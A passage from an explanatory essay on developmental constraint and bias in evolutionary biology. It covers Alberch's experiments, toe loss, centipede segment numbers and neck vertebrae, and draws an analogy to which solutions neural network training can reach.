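# Developmental constraints in evolution and the solutions neural network training can reach

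## What would it mean for evolution or training to be unable to reach a solution?

Evolutionary developmental biology (evo-devo) studies how organisms grow from a single cell and how that growth affects their evolution. One of its central questions is why animals have some forms and not others that are just as easy to imagine. For example, three numbers roughly describe how the tube of a coiled shell widens and winds as it grows. Changing them turns the outline of a snail into that of a clam, an ammonite or a brachiopod (a sea animal that resembles a clam). If each number is plotted along one edge of a cube, every conceivable coiled shell has a place inside the cube, but living species occupy rather little of it.

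A shell missing from the cube has two possible explanations. Animals with that shell may have arisen, perhaps many times, but died out because they left fewer descendants than their rivals. Or no such animal ever arose, because no change in the genes of any ancestor made its embryos grow that way. The gap in the cube looks the same in both cases. A similar question arises when a neural network, the kind of program behind most of today's artificial intelligence, ends up with one way of doing its task and not another. The missing solution may have scored worse on the training goal, or the training procedure may never have reached it.

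Biologists separate an organism's *genotype*, its inherited genetic make-up, from its *phenotype*, the body and behaviour that develop from it. Development is the process that leads from one to the other, in which cells divide, move, stick together, exchange chemical signals and die. Mutations change genotypes at random, meaning that they do not occur because they would be useful. Those that also change phenotypes add to the *variation* in a population. *Selection* occurs when some variants leave more offspring than others, and *fitness* is the measure of that success. The shell cube is a *morphospace*, an abstract space in which each point is a conceivable form. Salazar-Ciudad (2021) draws a simpler one in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, with the length of a limb along one axis and its width along the other. Each animal is a point, a population is a cloud of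 points, and evolution shifts the cloud.

### Alberch's thought experiment

In 1982 the Catalan embryologist Pere Alberch proposed a thought experiment to tell the two explanations apart. *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas* (Nuño de la Rosa and Müller, 2024) reproduces his scheme. It starts with a population whose forms are plotted in a morphospace. Selection is then reduced as far as possible by having the animals mate at random, without competition, for many generations, so that mutations selection would have removed now stay. If selection was what limited the forms, they should spread until they fill most of the space. If development limits them, they should gather in a few separate clusters, because development channels the genetic differences, however random, into a limited set of forms.

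If the forms that develop without selection fill the space of possible forms, selection must have made the gaps that exist in nature. If they cluster, selection cannot be the reason, since the experiment removed it. Nobody could run the test this cleanly, because an embryo too malformed to live will die whatever the experimenter does about competition, and a region may stay empty only because the right mutations have not had time to occur.

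Biologists who took selection to be the only force that sets the direction of evolution had to assume something like the first hypothesis, though they rarely stated it. Selection can act only on variants that exist, so it could steer a population in any direction only if variation were possible, and equally likely, in every direction. Salazar-Ciudad calls this the isotropic expectation and argues that no known kind of development could meet it. His example is a computer simulation of a flat sheet of cells. The cells along one border secrete a signal that weakens with distance. Cells that receive the signal contract on one face, more strongly where there is more of it, so the sheet folds inward most sharply near the border. Mutations that strengthen or weaken these interactions can change only how much the sheet curves overall or how quickly the curvature fades with distance from the border.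 A sheet that curved more sharply far from the border would need a differently wired set of genes, which would take many mutations of a much rarer type.

The argument seems right, and it makes Alberch's experiment unlikely to produce an evenly filled morphospace. But it doesn't establish how many clusters there would be or how far apart, which is what matters for evolution.

George Oster and Alberch gave the general picture in *Evolution and bifurcation of developmental programs*, also from 1982. Evolution has two steps. Random mutations first pass through development, which turns them into a set of phenotypes that is no longer random. Selection then sorts those phenotypes. The short version is that development proposes and selection disposes. (A 1985 paper by John Maynard Smith, Alberch and seven others supplied the standard definition of the biases and limits in the first step, under the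 name *developmental constraint*.)

In Salazar-Ciudad's hypothetical example, long, thin limbs would be the fittest, but development cannot make a limb both very long and very thin. The population then evolves limbs that are long but not so thin, or thin but not so long. Selection acts throughout, but the fittest form never appears. The book chapter *Adaptive Evolution* rejects treating selection and development as competing explanations, because adaptation needs both steps. We can still ask whether a particular form is missing because development cannot produce it or because selection eliminated it.

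### The same question about neural networks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its *weights*. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the units before it by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed rule to the sum and passes the answer on. The input might be the pixels of a photograph, and the output a probability that the photograph shows a cat. The overall rule that links inputs to outputs is the network's *function*. Different weights generally give a different function, and large networks have billions of weights, too many to choose by hand.

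Training chooses them. It usually starts from random weights and needs a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training goal, such as its average error on a collection of labelled photographs. *Gradient descent* works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

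w′ = w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the list of current weights, w′ is the list after the step, L is the loss, ∇L(w) is the list of slopes of the loss (one for each weight), and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Engineers mostly use *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which estimates the slopes from a small random sample of the data. A training run repeats the step thousands or millions of times.

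Each training step depends only on the slopes of the loss at the current weights. A much better setting of the weights may exist elsewhere, but training will move towards it only if the local slope happens to lead that way. Comparing the losses of two finished networks therefore shows which scores better, but not which one a run will produce or whether training can find either.

*From genotypes to organisms* (2020), a review of evolutionary theory, distinguishes between a genotype's generative properties, which concern how an organism uses it to build a phenotype, and its variational properties, which concern how changes in the genotype change the phenotype. The review notes that the most successful way of training networks relies on variational properties, specifically how changes in the weights change the error. Alberch's question was also about variational properties.

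### Two ways to map biology onto training

The comparison can run in two ways, and writers do not always state which they have in mind.

One version of the analogy treats training as evolution. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) matches the genotype to the weights, fitness to the negative of the loss, and the phenotype to the states of the network's units. The network's function is a better match for the phenotype here, because the usual loss depends only on outputs, and two networks with different internal states can give the same outputs. Development then corresponds to the *parameter-to-function map*, which *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) defines as a map M from the set of allowed weights W to the set of functions F, taking each w to the function f_w. The weight settings that yield the same function f form the *neutral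 space* of f, a term from biology, where many genotypes can produce one phenotype. Alberch had earlier drawn much the same picture for embryos, using a plane whose two axes are developmental parameters, divided into six regions, one for each phenotype. A phenotype with a large region is stable, since most small changes in the parameters leave it unchanged.

In the other mapping, training corresponds to development. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares the genome to the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and the adult's thinking to the trained network. Engineers take the place of evolution in this scheme. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, also treat training as development, but they compare evolution to the research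 field's choice among algorithms.

| In biology | If training is evolution | If training is development |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights | Code or description of the algorithm |
| Development | Parameter-to-function map | The training run |
| Phenotype | The network's function | The trained network's function |
| Selection | Pressure towards low loss | Researchers' choice among algorithms |

Byrnes's case against the evolutionary mapping is partly historical, since people invented the well-known learning algorithms directly rather than finding them by automated search. Byrnes adds that automated search suits programs that take little compute to run and are hopelessly complicated, such as image recognisers, while learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles. These arguments concern how engineers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a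 system with broadly human-level abilities. They do not count against the narrower use of the mapping here, which needs only a search through weights and a score for the results. Training an image recogniser, Byrnes's own example of a job for automated search, involves both.

From here on, training corresponds to evolution and the weights to the genotype, unless we say we are using the other mapping. Loss then corresponds to fitness, so a form that would be fit but is never produced corresponds to a low-loss solution that training never finds.

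The analogy between evolution and training is imperfect. Evolution works on a population, while an ordinary training run has a single set of weights. Mutations also occur without regard to fitness and are selected afterwards, whereas gradient descent uses the loss to choose each change. Training therefore has no separate step for proposing changes that an experimenter could run without selection. The nearest equivalent to Alberch's experiment is to draw weights at random, ignore the loss, and count how often each function appears. That frequency measures the size of the function's neutral space.

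*From the possible to the optimal* (Friedman, Tkačik and colleagues, 2026) connects the two subjects by using gradient descent to tune simulated gene networks like those that lay out an embryo's body. In one series, four genes had to switch on and off along the embryo so that their combined activity indicated a cell's position. Starting from 200 random settings, the runs reached many different patterns that did this about equally well. The researchers then also required the pattern to stretch or shrink with the length of the embryo. Only about a fifth of the runs fully succeeded, and 50 of 67 successful networks shared one general pattern, which resembles that of real fruit-fly embryos.

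Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations for such a narrow result. The extra requirement may leave few good solutions, or there may be many good solutions but only a few that gradient descent easily reaches. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Search methods that don't use gradients could help check, but they are too slow to sample thousands of networks and have their own biases. Repeatedly reaching the same solution is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a limit on what training can reach.

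### Impossible, too slow or merely less likely

"Evolution cannot reach this form" may mean that the form is impossible, that it would take too long to evolve, or only that other forms are more likely. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in their review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, define the reachability of a genotype as the probability of arriving at it from stated starting conditions through a series of single mutations that each raise fitness. Similarly, a solution can be called reachable by training if a stated procedure finds it with non-negligible probability in a feasible number of steps. In both cases, reachability depends on the starting point and the procedure as well as on the solution.

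In the simplest case, a solution is impossible because no genotype produces the form or no setting of the weights produces the function. For example, a network with a single layer of weights and a simple threshold at its output cannot output "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on and "no" otherwise, however long it trains. A form can also be possible but have no permitted route to it. Srivastava and colleagues describe an experiment on a bacterial gene in which five mutations together gave strong resistance to an antibiotic. The mutations can accumulate in 120 different orders, but resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them. If there had been no such orders, a population in which only improvements could spread would not have been able to acquire the five mutations one at a time, though a population that could survive a temporary loss of resistance might have. Some biologists, as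 Salazar-Ciudad notes, use "constraint" only for the impossible and "bias" for the less likely, though the common definition of "constraint" covers both.

A solution may be unreachable in practice because the route to it is too long. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, studied a standard model in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of K other genes. With K as low as 2, there are cases in which the number of steps on every uphill path from some starting points to a fitness peak grows exponentially with the number of genes. The population never gets stuck on the way, because an improving mutation is always available until it reaches a peak.

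In a later paper, Kaznatcheev gave an example with just 120 genetic positions in which a population would not reach the fitness peak in the time since the Big Bang, even with a new round of mutation and selection every second. Srivastava and colleagues, who quote the example, warn against applying it to nature. Nobody knows whether real organisms face such landscapes, and the models greatly simplify evolution. The result still shows that a population may not reach a peak in a feasible time even if every step improves its fitness.

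Some solutions are possible but less likely to arise. In *The arrival of the frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) simulated the evolution of RNA, a molecule whose sequence of chemical letters (the genotype) folds into a shape (the phenotype). Most sequences fold into a small minority of the possible shapes, and a mutation's chance of producing a given shape is roughly proportional to the share of all sequences that fold into it. In the simulations, common shapes could take over a population even though mutation could also have produced much fitter, rarer ones.

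If, to use invented figures, one mutation in a thousand produces a slightly better shape and one in a million produces a far better one, the slightly better shape will appear on average a thousand times for each appearance of the other. Selection can't favor the far better shape until it appears, and by then the slightly better one may have spread through the whole population. The population's new sequences may no longer be within one mutation of the far better shape.

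These claims need different evidence. A single specimen refutes the claim that a form is impossible, but testing the claim that a solution is unlikely takes many training runs from different starting points. The difference between unlikely and too slow is one of degree. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a success takes on the order of 1/p attempts. A few dozen runs will probably produce a solution that one run in ten finds. If only one run in a trillion finds it, the solution is still possible, but nobody will do enough runs to reach it.

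## What is a developmental constraint?

Biologists needed a definition of developmental constraint because they disagreed about how much selection can do. In 1979 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin published *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, which attacked what they called the adaptationist programme, the practice of dividing an organism into traits and explaining each by its usefulness. The spandrels of the title are the tapering triangles between the arches that hold up the domes of St Mark's in Venice. Resting a dome on four arches always creates these triangles, though mosaics fill them so neatly that a visitor might think the architect had wanted them. Gould and Lewontin argued that some features of organisms are by-products of this kind.

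As Amundson points out in *Two Concepts of Constraint* (1994), Gould and Lewontin complained that when one explanation by adaptation failed, biologists looked for another and never gave up the belief that the trait was an adaptation of some kind. They did not object that such explanations are untestable. They offered developmental constraint as one of several alternatives. They gave it little detailed treatment, but suggested that constraints might hold "the most powerful rein of all" over the paths open to evolution, a remark Menser (2003) quotes in *On the Evolutionary Significance of Developmental Constraints*.

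The population geneticists Brian Charlesworth, Russell Lande and Montgomery Slatkin replied in 1982. They defended neo-Darwinism, the theory that joins Darwin's natural selection to modern genetics, and held that it had always allowed for constraints of history and development. Brigandt, in *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability* (2015), finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper, since none of its mathematical models effectively incorporated such constraints. Charlesworth, Lande and Slatkin also doubted that development did much to stop selection from building up small changes. This doubt had better support, because most traits respond readily when breeders select for them. But Salazar-Ciudad notes that success with one trait at a time does not show that every combination of traits is available.

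### The 1985 definition

*Developmental Constraints and Evolution*, a 1985 paper by Maynard Smith, Alberch and seven others, defines a developmental constraint as "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes", or a limit on how much phenotypes can vary, that results from how the developmental system works, for instance from its structure or dynamics. The paper grew out of a conference that the philosopher Richard Burian organised at Mountain Lake in Virginia. Lande was also an author, so both sides of the argument were represented.

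The definition includes constraints that make a form unlikely as well as those that make it impossible. Suppose that, because of the way the foot grows in some species, 95% of the mutations that change the number of toes remove one and 5% add one. Animals with extra toes do occur, but the species is still under a developmental constraint. An extra toe is hard to produce whether it would increase the animal's fitness, reduce it or make no difference.

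Menser is puzzled that writers who disagree about so much else accept this definition. They include Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who give selection the leading role in evolution, and the biologist Brian Goodwin, who did not. The most likely explanation is that the definition commits them to little. One can agree that development makes some variants more common than others and still think the effect is too weak or too short-lived to change the course of evolution. Amundson complains that the 1985 paper is too cooperative, because it gives readers no sense of what the dispute was about.

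Maynard Smith and his co-authors separated universal constraints, which follow from physics or the properties of materials, from local ones, which hold only in particular groups of organisms. Menser gives their example of a universal constraint, the law of the lever. If a muscle pulls with force F at a distance a from a joint, the far end of the bone, at distance b, pushes with force

F × a/b

and moves b/a times as fast as the muscle shortens. Attaching the muscle closer to the joint makes the limb faster and weaker in the same proportion, unless something else compensates, such as a bigger muscle. The example fits the definition rather badly, since the law does not stop any shape of bone from developing. It only determines what a bone of that shape can do.

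Pigment patterns are a clearer case of physics affecting what develops. Waves of pigment production in the soft tissue that secretes a snail's shell leave bands on the shell, and geometrically similar patterns appear on feathers and mammal coats. Such patterns arise easily in very different animals, regardless of how the animals use them.

The 1985 paper uses palms as an example of a local constraint. Palms are monocotyledons and lack the process by which an oak adds wood and thickens its trunk. A palm trunk is therefore about equally wide from top to bottom and does not usually branch. Some palms do branch, but Maynard Smith and his co-authors did not think this refuted the constraint, because a constraint that a few lineages escape can still make one evolutionary path much more likely than another.

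How widely a constraint holds does not show how firmly it holds. All existing species build their proteins from the left-handed forms of amino acids, the small molecules that link up to make a protein. No law of physics requires this, and both left- and right-handed forms were around early in the history of life. The restriction may be an accident that later organisms never undid.

### Telling constraint from selection

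Selection can also leave forms missing, and the 1985 paper gives the example of kangaroos, which leap. A kangaroo that ran on two legs might eventually do better, but the first changes in that direction would make it a worse leaper, so selection would eliminate them. The absence of running kangaroos is therefore no evidence that kangaroo embryos cannot vary in that direction. (Selection's hold is not absolute either, since tree kangaroos climb.)

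Menser counts four ways in the paper to tell constraint from selection. Biologists can measure whether unusual animals leave fewer offspring, and whether a population has heritable variation in the direction evolution has not taken. Selection is at work if unusual variants keep arising and dying, but development is the more likely cause if they do not arise even in a large breeding experiment. An engineering argument can predict which form would work best, and a comparison of related species can show whether a feature persists in animals that live in very different ways. This last test is weaker than it looks because the feature may serve some purpose in all of those ways of life.

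Cullinane warns that stabilizing selection, which removes extreme variants, can look like a constraint. Cullinane measured the lengths of 29 parts of the skeleton in 15 species of mammal and found that, after allowing for body mass, the axial skeleton (which includes the spine) varied less than the limbs. Development might explain the difference, but so might stronger selection on the spine, and the measurements alone are not enough to tell which.

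In 2003 Michael Richardson and Ariel Chipman divided developmental constraints into *generative* constraints, which limit the variants that arise during development, and *selective* constraints, which limit the variants that survive. Buffering is a generative constraint, in which feedback in the developmental pathway cancels the effect of a mutation, so the phenotype stays the same. A selective constraint exists where one pathway helps build several organs, because a mutation that improves one organ is likely to damage another.

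The 1985 paper sorted constraints mainly by source, such as physics, the genetic system or an inherited pattern of growth. In Richardson and Chipman's scheme, physical limits can be either generative or selective constraints. The physical properties of an egg are a generative constraint when they restrict how the embryo inside it can change. The limit on what a body's materials can bear is a selective constraint, because a body that outgrows it can develop but cannot survive.

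Many of the variants eliminated by selective constraints die as embryos, so a biologist who looks only at adults will never see them. Under the 1985 definition, their absence among adults is not strictly a developmental constraint, because development did produce them. Yet these embryos often die more because of how their parts depend on one another than because of predators or climate. Alberch allowed for this in his thought experiment by recording lethal malformations separately.

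### Constraint on form and constraint on adaptation

Amundson argued that biologists used "constraint" in two senses. Developmental biologists meant a limit on form, the shapes and patterns that embryos can produce, while many evolutionary biologists meant a limit on adaptation, something that keeps an organism from being as fit as it could be.

Researchers who study how animals feed naturally look for limits on adaptation. They calculate which behaviour would bring in energy fastest, given the animal's abilities, and compare it with what the animal does. A bird that passes over the richer of two food sources may be unable to see the difference between them. Once the calculation includes that limit, the bird's choice may be the best it could make. In their 1986 book *Foraging Theory*, David Stephens and John Krebs concluded that biologists need a hypothesis about the best design before they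 have grounds for proposing a constraint. This seems right for constraints on adaptation, but an embryologist can discover a constraint on form by studying how tissues grow, without knowing what the finished part is for.

Amundson's main example is the arrangement of leaves on a stem. The leaves often form spirals, which tend to follow the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. In a 3/5 pattern, a leaf stands directly above an earlier one after five leaves and three turns round the stem, so each leaf is 3/5 × 360 = 216 degrees further round than the last. Patterns outside the series are rare.

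In 1988 Karl Niklas studied how the arrangement of a plant's leaves affects the light it receives. Computer simulations showed that leaves catch less light in some arrangements than in others, but that a plant can make up the loss by spacing its leaves further apart or tilting them. Niklas concluded that the arrangement was a "limiting factor" and not, strictly speaking, a developmental constraint.

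Graeme Mitchison had already tried in 1977 to explain why the patterns follow the Fibonacci series, without appealing to light. In Mitchison's model, the growing tip of the stem and the young leaves give off a substance that prevents new leaves from forming nearby. The next leaf appears at the first place below the tip where the substance is weak enough. This rule, like many others that keep new leaves apart, produces Fibonacci spirals, and the number of spirals increases as the growing zone widens. A sunflower head with an 89/144 pattern at its rim needs a growing zone that expands about thirtyfold.

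The two results are compatible. Plants can produce only certain leaf patterns, which is a constraint on form, but they can compensate for a poor pattern, so the limit need not constrain adaptation. Niklas cited Alberch in support of the view that leaf pattern is no constraint, although Alberch had not defined constraints by their effect on adaptation. A developmental biologist could easily have read Niklas as denying that leaf patterns are limited, when Niklas denied only that the limit leaves plants worse off.

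A constraint on form reduces adaptation only if one of the missing forms would have been fitter, and often nobody can tell whether one would have been. Four-limbed vertebrates have a single bone in each upper arm and thigh, and their development probably cannot produce two. It is hard to see how anyone could test whether two would serve them better. We therefore cannot infer that an animal's form is unconstrained from how well adapted it is, or that it is poorly adapted from a constraint on its form.

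Amundson did not think distinguishing the two meanings would end the dispute. Darwin explained a great deal about evolution without knowing how inheritance works, and neo-Darwinians thought they could leave out the details of development in the same way. Their critics had to show that those details explain something about the course of evolution that selection and genetics do not.

### From constraint to bias

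According to *Why are developmental constraints constraints*, the word "constraint" suited a time when biologists pictured selection as a force that drives populations towards higher fitness. The simplest way to add development to that picture was as something that resisted the force. But a mechanism that makes some changes hard may make others easy. If the bones of a limb grow in step, for instance, a single mutation can lengthen the whole limb in proportion. According to a group report that Amundson quotes, whenever someone at a 1981 conference in Berlin mentioned a "constraint", someone else reinterpreted it as an "evolutionary opportunity".

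In 2001 Wallace Arthur proposed the term *developmental drive* for this positive side, where development makes change in some direction more likely. *Developmental bias* covers both the positive and the negative side, and is now the usual term. Moczek (2019) describes a 2018 Santa Fe Institute workshop on developmental bias in *Biases in the study of developmental bias*.

Drive and constraint, in this sense, need not be separate processes. Suppose that 70% of the new variants in a population are larger than their parents and 30% are smaller. Someone who expected equal numbers could call this a drive towards large size or a constraint on small size, but neither word would apply without that expectation.

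### Biased compared with what?

In statistics, a bias is a systematic difference between an observed value and an expected one. Calling development biased therefore assumes the isotropic expectation, that variation would otherwise be equal in every direction. Salazar-Ciudad objects that nobody has a good reason to expect this, because without development there would be no limbs, and so no variation in limbs for it to distort. Salazar-Ciudad would instead describe the forms that a developmental mechanism produces when mutations alter it, which the paper calls the mechanism's *variational properties*.

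Another difficulty is that whether variation is even depends on what is measured. Suppose that a plant's leaves are circular, with radii that vary evenly between 1 and 2 centimetres. Half of the leaves then have a radius below 1.5 centimetres. The leaves' areas range from π to 4π square centimetres, but the smaller half falls within the lowest 42% of that range, so the leaves vary unevenly in area. Biology gives no general reason to prefer one measurement to the other.

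The objection also affects how to interpret the cube of coiled shells. Its three numbers come from a model of shell growth by David Raup, one of the 1985 authors. Salazar-Ciudad treats the empty regions as forms that development could produce, so their absence needs another explanation. This seems premature, because Raup's model describes the geometry of a growing tube, and the cells of a real mollusc may be unable to change the three numbers independently.

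Brigandt, who wrote before Salazar-Ciudad's paper appeared, defends the concept of constraint on the grounds that a concept can be useful for the research it organises, even if it explains little by itself. In the 1980s, constraint gave palaeontologists, anatomists and some evolutionary biologists the shared problem of why some variants arise more often than others and why certain traits change together. Brigandt regards constraint as one aspect of evolvability, a lineage's capacity to generate heritable variation that selection can use. This defence explains well why the concept caught on, but it does not answer the objection. Salazar-Ciudad agrees that the concept was useful but thinks biologists can now pursue the same questions without it.

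A more direct reply is to use random mutation as the baseline. Suppose an animal has three genes, each either on or off, and grows a spine on its tail unless all three are off. Seven of the eight possible genotypes then produce a spine. If one gene switches at random, the seven spined genotypes allow 7 × 3 = 21 different changes, and only three of them remove the spine, so the average chance of losing it is one in seven. Any change to the spineless genotype restores the spine. Since all the mutations are equally likely, this bias toward spines comes entirely from the rule that links genotype to phenotype.

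Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, describe two kinds of bias. They use "phenotype bias" to mean that some phenotypes have many more genotypes than others, and "developmental bias" to mean that random mutations do not produce variation equally in all directions. They mutate genotypes in computer models, including one of how ringed seals' teeth develop, to estimate the chance that one phenotype changes into another.

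This method answers most of Salazar-Ciudad's objection because it does not require anyone to imagine development without bias. It measures something close to variational properties, so the remaining disagreement is largely about the word "constraint". One difficulty is that researchers must decide when two forms count as the same phenotype, and dividing phenotypes more finely would change the counts. Real mutations are also not all equally likely, so a study of living organisms has to separate the effects of uneven mutation from those of development. Finally, nobody can list every genotype of an animal. Experimenters can cause mutations in a laboratory population and record the forms that appear, but the resulting frequencies may hold only for the starting genotypes.

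## What do animals show about the forms development makes easy or hard?

Besides causing mutations, experimenters can disturb embryos directly and see which forms result. If related species have evolved the same forms, development probably influenced the direction of evolution. The best-known experiment of this kind concerns the toes of frogs and salamanders.

### Lost toes

Some frogs and salamanders have fewer toes than their ancestors. Frogs tend to lose the first toe, on the inner side of the foot, while salamanders tend to lose the fifth and sometimes the fourth. In the early 1980s Alberch and Emily Gale studied embryos to find out why. Toes form one after another, in a different order in the two groups. According to the review *The role of timing in the development and evolution of the limb* (2023), the last toe to form is the first to disappear in evolution. Alberch and Gale suspected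 that a small limb bud, the swelling from which the leg grows, runs out of cells before it can make the last toe.

*The Logic of Monsters* (Sánchez Arteaga, 2024) describes an experiment on larvae of the clawed frog *Xenopus* and the axolotl, a salamander. The researchers pricked the left limb bud in four places and covered it for 25 minutes with filter paper soaked in colchicine, a drug that stops cells from dividing. They used the untreated right foot as a comparison and repeated the procedure without the drug to check that the handling was harmless. More than 90% of the animals survived. About a third lost a whole toe. In the frogs this was the first toe much more often than any other, and in the axolotls it was always the fifth.

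The same drug removed different toes, so the difference must come from the embryos. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller add that many mutations could have the drug's effect, because changes in how cells divide, move or stick together can all leave fewer cells in the bud. This does not rule out selection. *Digits Lost or Gained?* (2012), a study of dwarf salamanders, reports that toe loss in salamanders often accompanies a reduction in body size. Selection may have favoured small bodies, and development then determined which toe was lost.

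Alberch also concluded that selection is not the main cause of form. If it were, he argued, the drug should have produced malformed feet of every kind, but it produced only a few. This conclusion seems too strong. Explaining adaptation by selection does not require a drug to produce every conceivable foot, and past selection may have shaped the order in which the toes form.

In *Why Five Fingers?*, Galis, van Alphen and Metz (2002) object to the proposed mechanism, arguing that animals usually lose a digit by building it and then destroying it. An opossum embryo has five full-sized digit rudiments in its hand, and the first and fifth shrink later. In one legless lizard, limb buds begin to grow before their cells die. If embryos still start to form the missing digits, an initial shortage of cells cannot explain the loss. Galis and colleagues accept that the last digit to form is usually the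 first to be lost, but they argue that this is because most of the limb is complete by then, so removing that digit disturbs little else.

Nuño de la Rosa and Müller reply that Alberch and Gale wanted to know why frogs and salamanders lose different toes. The order in which the toes form explains this difference whether the last toe never begins to form or begins and then stops growing. This is a fair defence of the pattern, but it abandons part of the mechanism originally proposed.

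Mammals can lose toes through cell death or through an earlier change in how the limb bud is laid out, as the review *From limbs to leaves* (2015) notes. Kimberly Cooper and colleagues (2014) found extensive cell death around the remaining toes of horses, camels and jerboas, but in pigs they found the earlier change in layout and no extra cell death. In mutant mice with four toes, the populations of early limb cells also change before any toe is missing, according to *Single-cell profiling of penta- and tetradactyl mouse limb buds identifies mesenchymal progenitors* (2025). The evidence therefore supports the rule about which toe is lost first better than it supports any single explanation of how toes are lost.

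### Extra toes and malformed embryos

In a 1985 paper on why St Bernards often have an extra toe and poodles never do, Alberch suggested that if too few cells remove a toe, too many might add one. Large dogs do often have extra toes, but breeders have selected for a double toe in St Bernards. A large body is also not necessary, since the Norwegian Lundehund is a small dog whose breed standard requires at least six toes on each hind foot. Mutations in cats support the more general idea that extra cells can produce extra toes, since they add toes by keeping cells dividing for longer in part of the limb bud.

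One or two in every thousand human babies have an extra digit. Yet Galis and colleagues found no living mammal, bird or reptile species in which a true sixth digit had become normal, even where one would help. Moles dig and pandas grip with enlarged wrist bones or similar structures instead. Since mutation supplies extra digits, something must eliminate them, and Galis and colleagues attribute this to *pleiotropy*, the effect of one gene on several traits. For example, guinea pigs with one copy of a certain mutation have extra toes and seem healthy, but those with two copies have defects in almost every organ.

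The evidence from dogs and people is weaker. Lundehunds suffer from severe stomach and gut disease, but Galis and colleagues acknowledge that inbreeding might be the cause. About 85% of babies born with an extra toe have no other visible abnormality, though problems may appear later.

Alberch compared conjoined twins in humans and in a small fish, *Fundulus*, and found the same three types in both: a body that forks at the front; two complete bodies joined together (usually at the abdomen); and a small twin attached to a larger one. Two-headed animals turn up in many vertebrate groups, while three-headed ones are extremely rare. Such animals almost always die young, so selection for these forms cannot explain why they recur.

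This is about as close as nature comes to Alberch's thought experiment, in which forms accumulate without selection. It is better evidence than the absence of a form among healthy adults. Gilbert (2000), in *Developmental Constraints*, mentions that no known vertebrate limb has a middle digit shorter than the ones on either side, but such limbs may have arisen and failed. The weakness of the evidence from malformations is that they result from large disturbances of development, while most evolution probably proceeds by small ones. (Alberch did not think that monsters founded new species.)

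### Centipede legs

Adult centipedes have between 15 and 191 pairs of legs, and the number is almost always odd. In the long, thin soil centipedes, members of one species may have 47, 49 or 51 pairs, but not 48 or 50. It is hard to think of a way of life in which 47 and 49 pairs would both work but 48 would not. Young stone centipedes also walk with eight, ten and twelve pairs before they reach the adult fifteen, so an even number does not prevent walking.

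Ariel Chipman, Wallace Arthur and Michael Akam (2004) found a likely cause in the embryos of *Strigamia maritima*, a seashore centipede. Each pair of legs belongs to one segment of the body. As the segments form, a gene becomes active in stripes, one for every two segments. More stripes then appear between them and divide each double unit. A mutation that prolonged this process would tend to add segments two at a time.

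The explanation is incomplete. Brena and Akam (2013) later found that the last few segments of *Strigamia maritima* form singly, so something else must keep the total odd. No one has run a long breeding experiment to test whether selection could produce a population with even numbers. Selection can probably still change the number of leg-bearing segments in steps of two. British populations of the species have more segments in the south than in the north, though temperature during development may account for some of this difference.

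### Seven neck vertebrae

Mice, giraffes and whales all have seven neck vertebrae. Sloths and manatees are the only exceptions among mammals, according to *High incidence of cervical ribs indicates vulnerable condition* (2017), a study of woolly rhinoceroses, while the number varies considerably in other four-limbed vertebrates. Unlike the centipede pattern, this one is not a limit on what development can produce, because mammals with other arrangements arise regularly. The most common variant is a *cervical rib*, a small rib on the seventh vertebra, which has partly taken on the form of a chest vertebra.

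Galis, Metz and van Alphen (2018) report in *Development and Evolutionary Constraints in Animals* that about half of the fetuses and infants who die have cervical ribs, compared with about 1% of the general population. The rib itself does little harm. But the embryo fixes the identity of its vertebrae at a stage when signals connect most parts of the body, so a disturbance that changes the neck is likely to damage the heart, nervous system or kidneys as well. On this account, selection keeps the number of neck vertebrae at seven because changing it has harmful side effects.

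*Evo-Devo of the Human Vertebral Column* (2012) reports cervical ribs in an even higher proportion, 67% of more than 1,000 fetuses and infants who had died. It is difficult to choose a group to compare them with. A review, *The Epidemiological, Morphological, and Clinical Aspects of the Cervical Ribs in Humans*, cites a Finnish survey that found cervical ribs in 37.7% of 199 electively aborted fetuses. *Anatomical predisposition and neurological vulnerability to brachial plexus birth injury* (2026) reports a rate of about 40% in electively aborted fetuses, even those with no other abnormality, and mentions a suggestion that the ribs later fuse with the vertebra and disappear.

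If many of these ribs disappear with age, comparing dead fetuses with living adults greatly exaggerates the link between the ribs and death. 67% is still well above 40%, but the gap is much smaller than the gap between 67% and 1%. The connection between cervical ribs and serious abnormalities is better evidence, because researchers can look for it within a single group of fetuses.

Galis and colleagues also link cervical ribs to childhood tumours. In *Association of rib anomalies and childhood cancers*, Zierhut, Murati and colleagues (2011) examined X-rays of children with and without cancer and found that rib anomalies were associated with an acute leukaemia and with certain kidney and liver tumours. They counted rib anomalies of all kinds, so the result supports the claim about cervical ribs only indirectly. Childhood cancer is also so rare that it could add only a little to the selection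 against cervical ribs. If selection keeps the number of neck vertebrae at seven, most of it must happen before birth.

If the side effects of changing the number of neck vertebrae keep that number constant in most mammals, the exceptions, sloths and manatees, should either have lost those side effects or tolerate them. Varela-Lasheras and colleagues (2011) found skeletal abnormalities in both groups like those that accompany an unusual number of neck vertebrae in other mammals. They suggested that a slow metabolism and an inactive life make the side effects less harmful.

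The neck therefore fits Richardson and Chipman's category of selective constraint, in which the connections between parts of the embryo make most changes harmful. It does not fit the 1985 definition of a developmental constraint very well, because development readily produces the variants.

### A rule for molar teeth

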